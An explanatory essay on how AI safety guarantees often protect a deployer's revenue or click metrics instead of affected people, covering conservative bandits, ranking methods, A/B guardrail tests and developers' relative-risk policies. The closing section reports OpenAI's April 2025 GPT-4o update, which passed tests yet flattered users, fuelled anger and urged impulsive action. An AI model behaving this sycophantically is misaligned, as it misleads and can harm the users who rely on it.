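# AI safety guarantees that protect the deployer's metric, and how to write ones that protect the people affected

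## What a safety guarantee promises and to whom

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a statement that some quantity will stay within a limit under specified conditions. Some guarantees are mathematical theorems. Others are promises a company makes to the public, or rules its engineers follow before releasing a new version.

The quantity a safety guarantee protects can have nothing to do with injury. In *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, Gupta (2025) calls a new ranking system safe when it performs at least as well as the one in production, and in recommender systems performance usually means clicks or purchases. This is a legitimate technical usage, but readers can't tell from the word "safe" alone who is better off if the guarantee holds.

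Three parties matter. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system into use and gains or loses by its results. A user operates the system or views its output. A third party is a person whom the system affects but who neither deploys nor uses it. Users and third parties together are the affected people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws a similar line in NIST's *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks*, between end users and affected individuals, who "do not necessarily interact" with the system. (NIST's phrase "third-party entities" means something else: outside suppliers of data, models and services.)

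A hypothetical video app has 10 million users, a million of them teenagers. The company that runs it is the deployer. A boy whose classmates film him and post the clip is a third party, even if he has never installed the app. The company is about to release a new recommender, the software that picks each user's next video.

### How the deployer judges a new version

A business metric is a number a deployer uses to judge its own success, such as revenue, cost, clicks, time spent in the app, or retention (the share of users who come back). Companies often call this a KPI, short for key performance indicator.

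The company runs an A/B test to find out whether the new recommender improves these numbers. It gives the new version to a randomly chosen group of users, keeps another group on the old version, called the baseline, and compares the two groups. Because the company assigns users at random, a difference too large to be explained by chance suggests that the new recommender caused it.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. According to the paper, a platform with over 10 million monthly users runs between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, and a typical experiment lasts from three days to three months. Platforms often judge whether a change succeeded by a single number, the "overall evaluation criterion". In the workshop's standard case, a company changes a ranking algorithm,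 then tries to predict how many people will use the service daily six months later from seven days of clicks, likes, comments and return visits.

### Reliability and safety

Engineers distinguish reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that something does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. Safety concerns whether anyone is harmed. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012) gives the example of a chemical plant that is reliable but unsafe because it produces its chemicals without fail while releasing toxic material into the surroundings. Making chemicals is the plant's mission, and not harming the neighbours is a constraint on how it may pursue that mission. For the video app, viewing and revenue are part of the mission, and keeping teenagers away from self-harm content is a constraint.

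A system can cause harm even when every part works as specified. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Its legs produced stray signals as they unfolded during the descent. The software treated those signals as touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines, so the craft crashed. A recommender that accurately predicts what a distressed teenager will watch next, and then shows it, has not malfunctioned either. Making a system safer can also make it worse at its job. Dulac and colleagues note that aircraft carriers could reduce accidents by landing planes slowly and only in perfect weather, but this would compromise training for combat.

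Engineering standards take their safety vocabulary from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually cited as Guide 51, which two international standards bodies wrote for people who draft product standards. The guide defines harm as injury to people, or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and what counts as tolerable depends on society's current values, though cost and usefulness may also be considered. So a safe product may still occasionally hurt someone, and a limit on harm above zero is not objectionable in itself. The guide also tells drafters to consider the likely users, including people at greater risk because of age or disability, and "others affected by the product".

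NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that NIST is now revising, defines reliability and safety separately. A reliable AI system can "perform as required, without failure". A safe one does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state in which "human life, health ...".

Leveson counts financial and mission losses among the accidents that safety engineering should prevent. Under that wider definition, a revenue guarantee is a kind of safety guarantee, but the loss it prevents is the company's. To make clear what a guarantee protects, a deployer could follow ISO/IEC, which recommend replacing the word "safe" with the objective wherever possible, so that a "safety helmet" becomes a "protective helmet". A "safe release" whose only assurance concerns income would become a "revenue-protected release", which few readers would take as a promise to protect teenagers.

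### The parts of a guarantee

Formal work on AI safety already splits a guarantee into components. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) names three: a world model, which describes how the system's surroundings behave; a safety specification, the property that the system should satisfy; and a verifier, which supplies a proof or a probability bound that the system satisfies the specification, provided the world model is right. The definition does not restrict the property to harm. "Daily revenue stays above a floor" would qualify. To judge whom a guarantee protects, a reader has to ask about the people around it as well:

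1. Who gives it? A researcher who proves a theorem about an algorithm has promised nothing on behalf of the company that later installs it.
2. Who benefits? The answer is whoever would lose if the quantity crossed its limit.
3. What is the protected quantity, and what is the limit? Someone must be able to count it.
4. What is the baseline? "No worse than now" accepts whatever harm the current version does. An absolute limit needs no baseline.
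5. What is the quantifier? The limit may hold on average, for each group, for each person or at every moment. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that can never afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue, at any point in time. A limit that held only at the end of the year could leave that company without cash in March.
6. How probable is failure? Wu and colleagues keep revenue above its floor with probability 1 − δ, where the company chooses δ. At δ = 0.05, the chance that revenue ever drops below the floor is at most one in twenty.
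7. What does it assume? Gupta warns that earlier guarantees for ranking systems fail when real users click differently from the way the mathematics supposes.
8. Who checks it, and with access to what data?
9. What follows a breach? The deployer might withdraw the new version, pay someone, tell a regulator, or do nothing.

### Three guarantees for one recommender

Suppose the video company has tracked revenue and rule-breaking views for years, and has only just drafted a promise about self-harm. Its guarantees for the new recommender are these:

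- Revenue: daily revenue will not fall more than 1%.
- Rule-breaking views: the share of views that go to rule-breaking videos (their prevalence) will not rise.
- Self-harm: the recommender will lead no more than 1 in 10,000 teenage users a month to self-harm content.

| Part | Revenue | Rule-breaking views | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giver | The company | The company | The company |
| Who benefits | The company and its investors | Users as a whole; advertisers; the company's reputation | Teenage users |
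| Protected quantity | Income per day | Rule-breaking views divided by all views | Teenagers led to self-harm content, divided by all teenage users |
| Baseline | Income under the old recommender | The share under the old recommender | None; the limit is absolute |
| Quantifier | Every day, for the sum over all users | On average over all views | Every month, for one age group |
| Probability of failure | No figure | No figure | No figure |
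| Assumptions | Season and advertising prices stay comparable | The rules do not change; reviewers label a fair sample of views | The company knows which users are teenagers and has defined "led to" |
| Checker | The company's accountants, then its auditors | The company's own reviewers | Nobody yet |
| After a breach | The company restores the old recommender | The company reports a higher figure | Nothing yet |

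A teenager has been "led to" self-harm videos if the recommender shows them ten or more in one month and they did not search for them. The limit then allows 100 such teenagers among the app's million. If the new recommender leads 400 teenagers to such videos, about 50 videos each, the company has broken its self-harm guarantee by a factor of four.

The guarantee on rule-breaking views still holds. If each of the 10 million users watches 1,000 videos a month, the app records 10 billion views. Suppose that under the old recommender 10 million of these, or 0.1%, broke the rules. The 400 teenagers account for 20,000 self-harm views, or two in every million views on the app. Even if every one of those views breaks the rules and adds to the old total, the new recommender could offset them by removing 500,000 views of scams and spam. The total would then fall to 9.52 million, or 0.0952% of views,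 and the company could truthfully announce an improvement.

The change hardly affects revenue either. If all users bring in the same income and all 400 teenagers delete the app, the company loses 0.004% of its revenue. The loss would reach the 1% limit only if 100,000 users left, 250 times as many. The teenagers may not leave at all, and if they watch more than before, revenue goes up.

Conversely, a server fault that took the app offline for a day would wipe out that day's revenue without steering any teenager towards anything.

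The self-harm guarantee names the right people and a quantity that matters to them, but the table shows that it has the least force of the three, with no one to check it and no penalty for breaking it. Its limit of a hundred teenagers a month also allows for as many as 1,200 different teenagers over a year. Whether that is tolerable in the sense of Guide 51 depends on society's values, but the company decided it alone.

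### Why deployers guarantee business metrics

Much of this preference is reasonable. A deployer already measures its business metrics. The app's servers log every view and payment, but they don't log whether a video hurt someone. Business metrics also change quickly, and a collapse in one often means the product is broken. If the new recommender fails to load videos on older phones, watch time on those phones can drop within the hour, and a revenue guarantee pushes the company to fix a fault that its users also want fixed.

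Speed matters more now that companies let AI agents run experiments. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, in which agents propose changes to the recommender, write the code and judge the A/B tests. In three weeks, three of these automated workers turned 374 ideas into 10 launchable releases. The team reports gains of 0.561% more time in the app and over 100 million yuan in annualised revenue. To catch a change that "genuinely harms the ecosystem", the system combines several business objectives into a weighted score. The team recognises that a change can improve an internal score while damaging long-term user experience, which is one reason they insist on tests with real users.

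Short-run business results also predict long-run results fairly well. Most of the experts Sigerson and colleagues gathered thought effects rarely change direction over time. In 95% of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the decision at two weeks matched the decision at two months. The reversals that do occur tend to involve the quality of content. Facebook removed some quality filters, including those against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users viewed about 0.4% more than other users, but after two years they were less active. A patient deployer therefore has some commercial reason to care about quality. However, the same experts concede that systematic public evidence on these trajectories is scarce, and the comparisons measure early and later use and income, not whether anyone came to harm.

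Companies call their most important long-term outcome a "north star", and it is hard to measure even when it is money. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) examines one platform's north star, profit during the test and the four weeks after it, alongside 69 quicker measures. Only about 10% of the variation in measured profit effects across experiments reflected real differences, and the rest was noise. For the median quick measure, the real share was 76%. This difference explains the appeal of proxy metrics, which are quick stand-ins for slow outcomes. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, describes them as a common way to make experiments faster and more precise.

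Rare harms are even harder to detect. If the video company tries the new recommender on 1% of its users for a month, 10,000 teenagers receive it. The company should expect one case among them at the permitted rate and four cases at four times that rate. Even at the higher rate, there would be one case or none about 9% of the time by chance, and the company would find any cases only if someone looked through what those teenagers had watched.

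## Reading a guarantee of "no worse than the current system"

Much of the research on safe machine learning defines safety as Gupta does, by comparison with the system already in use. Whether such a guarantee protects anyone besides the deployer depends on how the deployer measures performance and on what the old system does to people.

### Zonlex and its revenue floor

Wu and colleagues imagine a company called Zonlex that can never afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue. Its website earns a small sum for every click. The manager wants software that tests new landing pages on real visitors and learns which one earns the most, but fears that the trials will cost too much before they pay off.

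Researchers call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. In each round the software picks one option, or arm, and records the reward from that arm only. For Zonlex, a round is one visit, an arm is a page design and the reward is a click. The software's regret is the difference between the total reward it received and what it would have received by choosing the best arm every time. Standard bandit algorithms keep regret low in the long run but put no limit on early losses.

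Wu and colleagues add a limit. They treat the current page as a default arm with average reward μ₀, and let the company choose α, the fraction it can afford to lose. After every round t, the software must satisfy

expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

For Zonlex, α is 0.1. The budget is the left side minus the right side, and the software may experiment only while the budget stays at zero or above.

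Suppose 5% of visitors click on the default page. Each default visit adds 0.05 clicks to the left side and 0.045 to the right, so the budget grows by 0.005. After 10,000 default visits, the budget is 50 clicks. Each visit to a page that nobody clicks on reduces it by 0.045, so a budget of 50 clicks allows about 1,111 such visits.

The limit applies to the running total, so it is looser than it sounds. If Zonlex shows the default page for 100 days, it can then get no clicks for the next 11 days and still meet the limit. The limit also applies to expected clicks, so actual clicks can fall below the floor through bad luck.

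The algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose, Conservative UCB, handles each visit as follows:

1. For every alternative page, it calculates a range that very probably contains the page's true click rate. The fewer the trials, the wider the range.
2. It selects the page whose range has the highest top end. This is the standard "upper confidence bound" rule, which favours pages that have done well or that few visitors have seen.
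3. It works out what the budget would be in a bad case, using the bottom end of the range for that page and for every alternative shown so far.
4. If this pessimistic budget is zero or more, it shows the selected page. Otherwise it shows the default.
5. It records whether the visitor clicked and updates the range.

At the start, the low end of the estimate for an untried page is zero, so a single trial could lose 0.045 clicks. Zonlex therefore has to show the default page nine times before it can try a new one once.

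The constraint then holds at every round with probability at least 1 − δ, and Wu and colleagues prove that enforcing it adds fairly little regret. A naive alternative, which saves up the whole budget before it tries anything, multiplies regret by a factor that grows with 1/(αμ₀), which is 200 for this website. Conservative UCB only adds a term that grows with 1/(αμ₀), and no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. In simulations where the average reward was 0.5 for the default, 0.6 for the best alternative and 0.4 for three others, Conservative UCB eventually collected almost as much reward as an algorithm without the constraint.

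### Judging a new system from the old one's logs

Conservative UCB learns by trial, whereas safe policy improvement starts from records the old system has already produced. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as which video to show next. The goal is to find a better policy without releasing a worse one by mistake.

As Gupta recounts, Thomas and colleagues (2015) use the old policy's logs to estimate a new policy's performance, with an interval that very probably contains the true value. A cautious deployer can then choose to release the new policy only if the bottom of the interval is above the old policy's performance. Jagerman and colleagues used this idea in a method that chooses between the old policy and the new one. Laroche and colleagues (2019) made the fallback more selective. Their new policy copies the old one wherever the logs contain too few examples of an action in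 a given situation, and can depart from it elsewhere to improve performance.

Gupta applies the same thinking to rankings, such as search results, where the danger comes from how rankers learn from clicks. Users click more on the top results, so a raw click count reflects position as much as quality. The usual correction gives a click more weight if few users would have looked at that position. If one user in ten looks at the eighth result, a click there counts as ten. This is right on average, but an accidental click also counts as ten, so a ranker trained on a small log can end up worse than the one it replaces.

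Gupta's remedy is to optimise a lower confidence bound, a figure that true performance exceeds with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound is the estimate minus a penalty:

penalty = √(D × Z/N × (1 − δ)/δ) + √((1 − δ)/(δN))

N is the number of logged searches, and Z is the total attention that users give to a page of results. D measures how differently the new and production rankings spread that attention over documents, and equals 1 if they spread it identically. Gupta calls the method exposure-based risk minimisation because a document's exposure is the attention users give it. When there is little data, the penalty keeps the new ranking close to the production ranking. For example, if the log holds a single click, on a document far down the page, the ranker raises that document a little instead of moving it to the top, as it would without the penalty. With a hundred times as much data,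 the penalty is a tenth of the size.

Gupta tested the method on three public datasets in which human judges had graded how relevant each document was to a query. A ranker trained on 3% of the grades served as the production system, and a simulation supplied the clicks. The new method caught up with the production ranker after about 125, 350 and 400 searches on the three datasets. The usual correction without a penalty needed about 1,100, 10,000 and 11,000 searches. With a billion searches, the two methods did equally well.

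These are good results, but the theorem doesn't explain them at such small numbers of searches. With δ = 0.05 and 400 searches, Z is about 1.46 in Gupta's simulation, so even a ranking identical to the production ranking incurs a penalty of 0.48 clicks per search. No ranking in that simulation could average more than 0.44, so the guarantee is only that clicks won't fall below a negative number. At a million searches the penalty shrinks to about 0.01, which is small enough for the guarantee to be informative. The strength of the guarantee also depends on δ. Gupta later extends the method to a more realistic model of clicking and, in the main comparison, sets δ to 0.95, which means the bound is guaranteed to hold with a probability of only at least 5%.

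Both versions also assume that the model of user clicks is accurate. Gupta's other method, proximal ranking policy optimisation (PRPO), drops this assumption. During training, it divides the weight of a document's new position by the weight of its old one, with higher positions weighted more. Once this ratio passes a preset limit, moving the document further adds nothing to the training objective. With a limit of 1.15 and standard weights, there is no added benefit in moving a document that the production ranker put sixth above fourth.

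Gupta proves that the limits can be set to keep the new ranking's performance within any chosen tolerance of the old one's, however users behave. To test this, Gupta simulated users who mostly clicked on irrelevant documents. With the tightest limits, PRPO never fell below the production ranker after about 400 searches. With looser ones, it lost at most about 10%, 12% and 20% on the three datasets. The penalty method did far worse, because its penalty shrinks as data accumulate, even when the data are misleading.

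Gupta acknowledges that the limits PRPO uses to prevent a ranking from getting much worse also prevent it from getting much better. Gupta therefore suggests loosening them as the log grows. A deployer who does so gradually gives up the unconditional guarantee, and should say how loose the limits are at release.

### Running the checklist

In all three cases the givers are researchers, so no company has promised anything. Anyone can check the proofs, but only the deployer has the logs needed to check whether the assumptions hold, and nothing follows from a breach unless the deployer decides that something should. The other parts differ:

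| Part | Conservative UCB | Exposure-based risk minimisation | PRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected quantity | Expected clicks or revenue since the start | Expected clicks per search | Relevance of the results, weighted by position |
| Limit | 1 − α times the default's total | The estimate minus the penalty | A chosen distance from the production ranking's score |
| Baseline | The default option | The production ranker | The production ranker |
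| Quantifier | Every round, for the sum over all visitors | On average over searches | For each query |
| Probability of failure | At most δ | At most δ | Zero, if the limits are tight enough |
| Main assumptions | Each option's average reward stays the same | Users click as the model supposes | None about how users click |

Zonlex's floor protects Zonlex, while Gupta's guarantees protect relevance, which the ranker estimates from clicks. Users benefit to the extent that a click means they found what they wanted. But relevance measures how well a document matches what someone is looking for, and a harmful document can match perfectly. If a distressed teenager keeps opening self-harm videos, the ranker will score the next one as highly relevant. It will also give a high score to the clip of the boy whose classmates filmed him, if enough of them watch it.

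### Adding a variable for harm

To see the gap, suppose each visit has a second outcome, H, which is 1 if the visitor is harmed and 0 if not. The default page gets clicks from 5% of visitors and harms none. A new page gets clicks from 6% and harms 1%.

Every visit to the new page adds 0.06 clicks to the total and raises the floor by 0.045, so the budget grows by 0.015. After a million visits, the company is 15,000 clicks above the floor and has hurt 10,000 people. It can continue indefinitely without violating the constraint. A stricter α doesn't help, because the new page earns more clicks than the default and so passes even when α is zero and no loss is permitted. Lowering δ only increases the company's confidence that its clicks will stay above the floor.

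The algorithm also steers visitors toward the harmful page, because it minimises regret and counts each visit to the harmless default as a loss of 0.01 clicks. Given enough visits, it will show the harmful page to almost everyone.

A revenue floor does limit harm that drives people away, because that harm happens to reduce revenue. Suppose the harmful page earns clicks from only 2% of visitors. Each visit uses up 0.025 clicks of the budget, so the 50 clicks that Zonlex saved up over 10,000 default visits allow 2,000 visits to the page, and 20 people are harmed before the software has to stop.

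### When the current system is the harmful one

So far the default has been harmless. Wu and colleagues describe it as always safe to play, which is true for the budget. Gupta assumes that the production ranker is safe because it already serves real users, but many harmful systems do too.

Suppose instead that the default page hurts 2% of visitors, and that a harmless alternative gets clicks from 4% of visitors, compared with 5% for the default. Each visit to the alternative uses up 0.005 clicks of the budget, the same amount that a default visit adds. In the long run, Zonlex could show the harmless page to at most half of its visitors without breaking its revenue guarantee. A guarantee that people read as a safety measure would then prevent Zonlex from showing everyone the safer page.

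Falling back on the old system makes this worse. When data are scarce, all of these methods stay close to the baseline, so more of the existing harm remains when the alternatives are uncertain. PRPO's limits also keep rankings close to the baseline. With a limit of 1.15, training gives no additional reward for moving the production ranker's top document below second place, however strongly the clicks count against it.

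Measuring harm directly doesn't solve the problem if the guarantee is relative. Suppose the video company promises that its new recommender will lead no more teenagers to self-harm content than the old one, which led 400 a month to it. The company can keep that promise indefinitely while breaking its absolute limit every month. If it also allows itself a 10% margin, and each release becomes the baseline for the next, the number could rise from 400 to more than 1,000 a month after ten releases that all pass.

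"No worse than now" is a good guarantee about harm if the harm done now is known and tolerable. Anyone who receives such a guarantee should ask for the current system's rate of harm. If the deployer has never measured that rate, the guarantee sets no known limit on harm.

### Could the reward measure harm instead?

A defender of this research can fairly answer that the mathematics doesn't depend on what the reward measures. Conservative UCB needs a reward whose average lies between 0 and 1, and clicks are only one example. Wu and colleagues mention dialogue systems and educational games, where a designer may fear that experimenting with poor strategies will do more harm than good. If the reward is 1 for every visitor who leaves unharmed, the same theorem gives a lower bound on the number of unharmed visitors.

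The substitution works, but α has to change with it. At α = 0.1, the company could harm one visitor in ten. To allow only one extra case of harm in 10,000, it would have to set α to 0.0001. If nearly everyone leaves the default page unharmed, μ₀ is close to 1, and 1/(αμ₀) rises from 200 to about 10,000. The part of the regret due to the safety constraint also grows about fiftyfold, so the software learns much more slowly.

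The budget would also allow the company one additional injury for every 10,000 default visits, and the company could save up this allowance and use it later. Saving up makes sense for revenue, since last month's income can cover this month's shortfall, but it doesn't help an injured visitor that earlier visitors were fine. The algorithm also has to learn the outcome of each visit, which is easy for a click but often impossible for an injury. Seldonian algorithms, another family of methods, avoid the substitution by leaving the reward alone and putting a harm measure in a separate constraint.

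The defender is also right that broken rankings hurt users as well as companies. On one of Gupta's datasets, after 400 searches, the production ranker and the penalised method both scored 0.635, while the usual correction scored 0.576. A score of 1 would mean that the top five results match the judges' grades perfectly. People who search for medical or legal information are better off with the higher score, so a relevance guarantee has some value for them, as long as nobody presents it as a guarantee against harm.

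### Relative risk in AI developers' frameworks

Some AI developers make a similar comparison without the mathematics. They weigh the risk of a new model against a baseline of the risk from models that others have released.

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Until February 2026, the company had committed to reducing its own models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It now recommends its strongest measures for the whole industry and declines to commit to them alone. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had also warned in older versions that it might revise key commitments if competitors didn't adopt similar ones.

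The current policy allows Anthropic to justify going ahead partly by "marginal risk analysis". This means arguing that its own systems add relatively little risk, given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic reasons that if one careful developer paused while the rest carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe.

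This argument has force for a single company, but it runs into the harmful-baseline problem when several companies use it. Suppose five developers sell equally capable models, any one of which could help a terrorist build a weapon. Withdrawing one model changes little, because the terrorist can turn to another. Each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, all five can keep selling, and the public faces the same danger as before. No single company can remove that danger, but the five together could, and so could a government that regulated them all.

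Anthropic has attached conditions that address part of this. It must acknowledge significant absolute risk in its risk reports even where the marginal contribution is small. If industry-wide risk is high and the company relies on a marginal argument, it must also publish how its models and protections compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. These conditions make the comparison public, but they don't cap the risk Anthropic may accept.

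*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, is sympathetic on balance. GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

An absolute standard applies in some circumstances. If Anthropic has developed or will imminently develop a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. "Highly capable" refers to a threshold for automating AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told US securities regulators on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. Anthropic does not consider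 Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model at the time, to have met the threshold. Even if the capability condition is now met, the promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so this standard also depends on what competitors do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* starts from an absolute requirement that the company not deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which drew criticism, as Fortune (2025) reported. The company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still applied the framework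 to a new model and linked to the April 2025 update.

Before it adjusts anything, OpenAI commits to confirming that the risk landscape has really changed, announcing the adjustment publicly, checking that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeping its safeguards "at a level more protective". The check on overall risk is the most valuable of these to the public, but it is also relative to the existing level of risk. Once a competitor has released a dangerous model without safeguards, overall risk has already risen, and a second such model may add little to it.

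## Reading a passed release test or a guardrail metric

Companies usually compare a new version with the current one by running A/B tests, not by proving theorems. One test can return dozens of numbers, some better than before and some worse, so the company needs a rule for deciding whether to release the new version. A version that meets the rule has passed. Whether the rule protects users depends on which numbers it includes and how much worse each may get.

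### How Spotify and Airbnb clear a change

The music service Spotify has published its rule. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, sort the numbers from a test into four types:

- A success metric is one that the team wants to improve.
- A guardrail metric may worsen, but not by more than a set margin.
- A deterioration metric must show no statistically significant worsening, however small. Spotify also treats every success and guardrail metric this way.
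- A quality metric checks the experiment itself, for example whether each group received its intended share of users.

Spotify's system recommends release only if at least one success metric improves significantly, every guardrail metric stays within its margin, no metric worsens significantly, and no quality test finds a fault.

In the paper's example, a team wants people to play more minutes of music. The team uses podcast minutes as a guardrail metric, so that music doesn't grow at the expense of podcasts, and the share of users whose app crashes as a deterioration metric. The crash metric protects both listeners and Spotify, since crashes are bad for both, while the podcast metric protects another part of Spotify's business. Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics*, a plainer account of the same rule, adds that every experiment includes certain critical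 business metrics as deterioration metrics.

Schultzberg and his co-authors compare guardrail metrics to the safety endpoints of a clinical trial. The statistics are alike, but a safety endpoint records something that happens to a patient, such as a heart attack, while a guardrail metric can be any number the company doesn't want to get worse.

InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) reports that Airbnb introduced guardrails to stop one team from improving its own metrics at another team's expense. An experiment goes to review if a metric falls by more than a threshold, or if the result is too imprecise to judge. For especially sensitive metrics, such as revenue, any significant fall triggers a review. People can overrule the guardrails, and of the about 25 experiments flagged each month, Airbnb eventually stopped about five.

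These systems do catch many bad changes. Schultzberg's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* reports that guardrail metrics trigger rollbacks in 42% of Spotify's experiments. In the two parts of the company that run about 80% of its experiments, only about 12% of experiments find a winner. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* concludes that without testing, the company would have released more harmful or neutral changes than helpful ones. "Harmful" here means harmful to the metrics, which include crashes and slow loading as well as the company's own results.

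### The non-inferiority test

Schultzberg describes two ways to test a guardrail metric. With an inferiority test, the company looks for evidence that the new version is worse, and releases the change if it finds none. With a non-inferiority test, it requires evidence that the new version is not worse by more than the margin. Spotify's teams usually start with inferiority tests, and almost all adopt non-inferiority tests within a year.

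Call the true effect of the change δ and the margin M, for a metric where higher is better. The non-inferiority test weighs two hypotheses:

null hypothesis: δ ≤ −M (the change loses at least the margin)

alternative: δ > −M (it loses less than the margin, or gains)

The company starts from the null hypothesis and clears the change only if the data reject it.

Suppose the video company wants to protect the time people spend in its app. Users watch 60 minutes a day on average, with a standard deviation of 60 minutes, and the margin is 1%, or 0.6 minutes. The company accepts a 5% chance of clearing a change that really loses 0.6 minutes, and wants an 80% chance of clearing a change that has no effect. The standard formula gives the number of users it needs in each group:

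n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² × (60 / 0.6)² ≈ 124,000

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. Halving the margin quadruples the number of users needed, to about 495,000 per group.

The two kinds of test can give opposite results for the same measured loss. Suppose the new recommender lowers watch time by 0.4%. With 37,500 users in each group, the 90% confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.6% to a gain of 0.8%. The change passes the inferiority test because the loss is not statistically significant, but it fails the non-inferiority test because a loss of more than 1% remains plausible. With 600,000 users in each group, the interval runs from a loss of 0.7% to a loss of 0.1%. The change now passes the non-inferiority test, although the company can be fairly sure that it lowers watch time. Spotify's full rule would block it, since it forbids any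 significant deterioration.

The claim that a test "found no significant harm" is hard to interpret without the number of users who took part. An inferiority test blocks a release only if it detects significant harm, so a small one will pass almost anything. Detecting a rise in rare injuries takes far more users than detecting a change in watch time.

A non-inferiority test doesn't reward small samples in this way, but a harmful system can still pass it if the harm measure detects too little. *Through the looking glass*, a paper on medical trials, points out that a trial unable to tell a good treatment from a useless one may still find the two "non-inferior", because it detects no difference between them. Similarly, if the video company counts self-harm content by the number of teenagers who report it, and teenagers hardly ever report it, both groups will score close to zero and the new recommender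 will pass.

Adding guardrails also increases the number of users an experiment needs. If ten independent guardrail metrics each have an 80% chance of clearing a harmless change, the chance that all ten clear it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. To bring it back to 80%, Schultzberg and his co-authors divide the permitted 20% failure rate by the number of guardrails plus one, where the extra one covers the success metrics. Each test then needs a 98.2% chance of clearing a harmless change, and the video company would need about 279,000 users per group instead of 124,000. A team that proposes a new guardrail for harm is therefore asking everyone else to run longer experiments. Test users are scarce even at Spotify, where more than 58 teams ran 520 experiments on the mobile home screen in one year.

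### How permitted losses add up

Schultzberg values the margin because it forces a team to decide how much of one metric it will give up for another. But a margin limits only the loss from a single release, and losses compound over many releases, as the increases in self-harm cases did under the video company's 10% margin. Ten releases that each lose 1% leave 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, of the starting level, and a hundred leave 36.6%.

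That is close to the worst case, because a change that really loses 1% should pass a test with a 1% margin only one time in twenty. Smaller losses pass more often. With 124,000 users per group, a change that loses 0.5% passes about a third of the time, and ten such changes would leave 95.1% of the metric. If 12% of the 520 experiments on Spotify's home screen led to a release, there would be about 62 releases in a year, and an average loss of 0.1% per release on some metric would leave 94% of it. Spotify's ban on significant deterioration blocks such changes only when the experiment is large enough to detect the loss.

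Improvements can offset the losses, and a company will notice if its total revenue drifts down. But it may not notice a slow decline in something it checks only one release at a time.

Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. If drug B is slightly worse than drug A, and a later trial finds drug C "non-inferior" to B, patients can end up with a drug much weaker than A, even though every trial succeeded. Gladstone and Vach's *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (2014) uses the margins from 174 medical trials to simulate how often a treatment that passes is really worse than the standard one. In the middle scenario, where 69% of all new treatments are worse, the median was 56%. In a more optimistic scenario, where half are worse, about 36% of the treatments that passed were worse on average. These figures depend on the assumed quality of the new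 treatments, but the usual margins let many inferior ones through in every scenario.

*A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, proposes basing the margin at least partly on the original evidence that the first drug beat a placebo, not only on the latest comparison. A deployer can do something similar by keeping a small group of users on last year's version and comparing every release with that group as well. For a measure of harm, it is simpler to set an absolute limit.

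### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update had passed the company's tests, but it made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, explains how this happened.

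OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, which are scored using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI also changed how the model handled memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

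Before release, the update went through several kinds of review:

- Offline evaluations scored the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The results generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations could block a release. They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about suicide and health.
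- Expert testers talked to the model at length, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that its behaviour felt slightly off.
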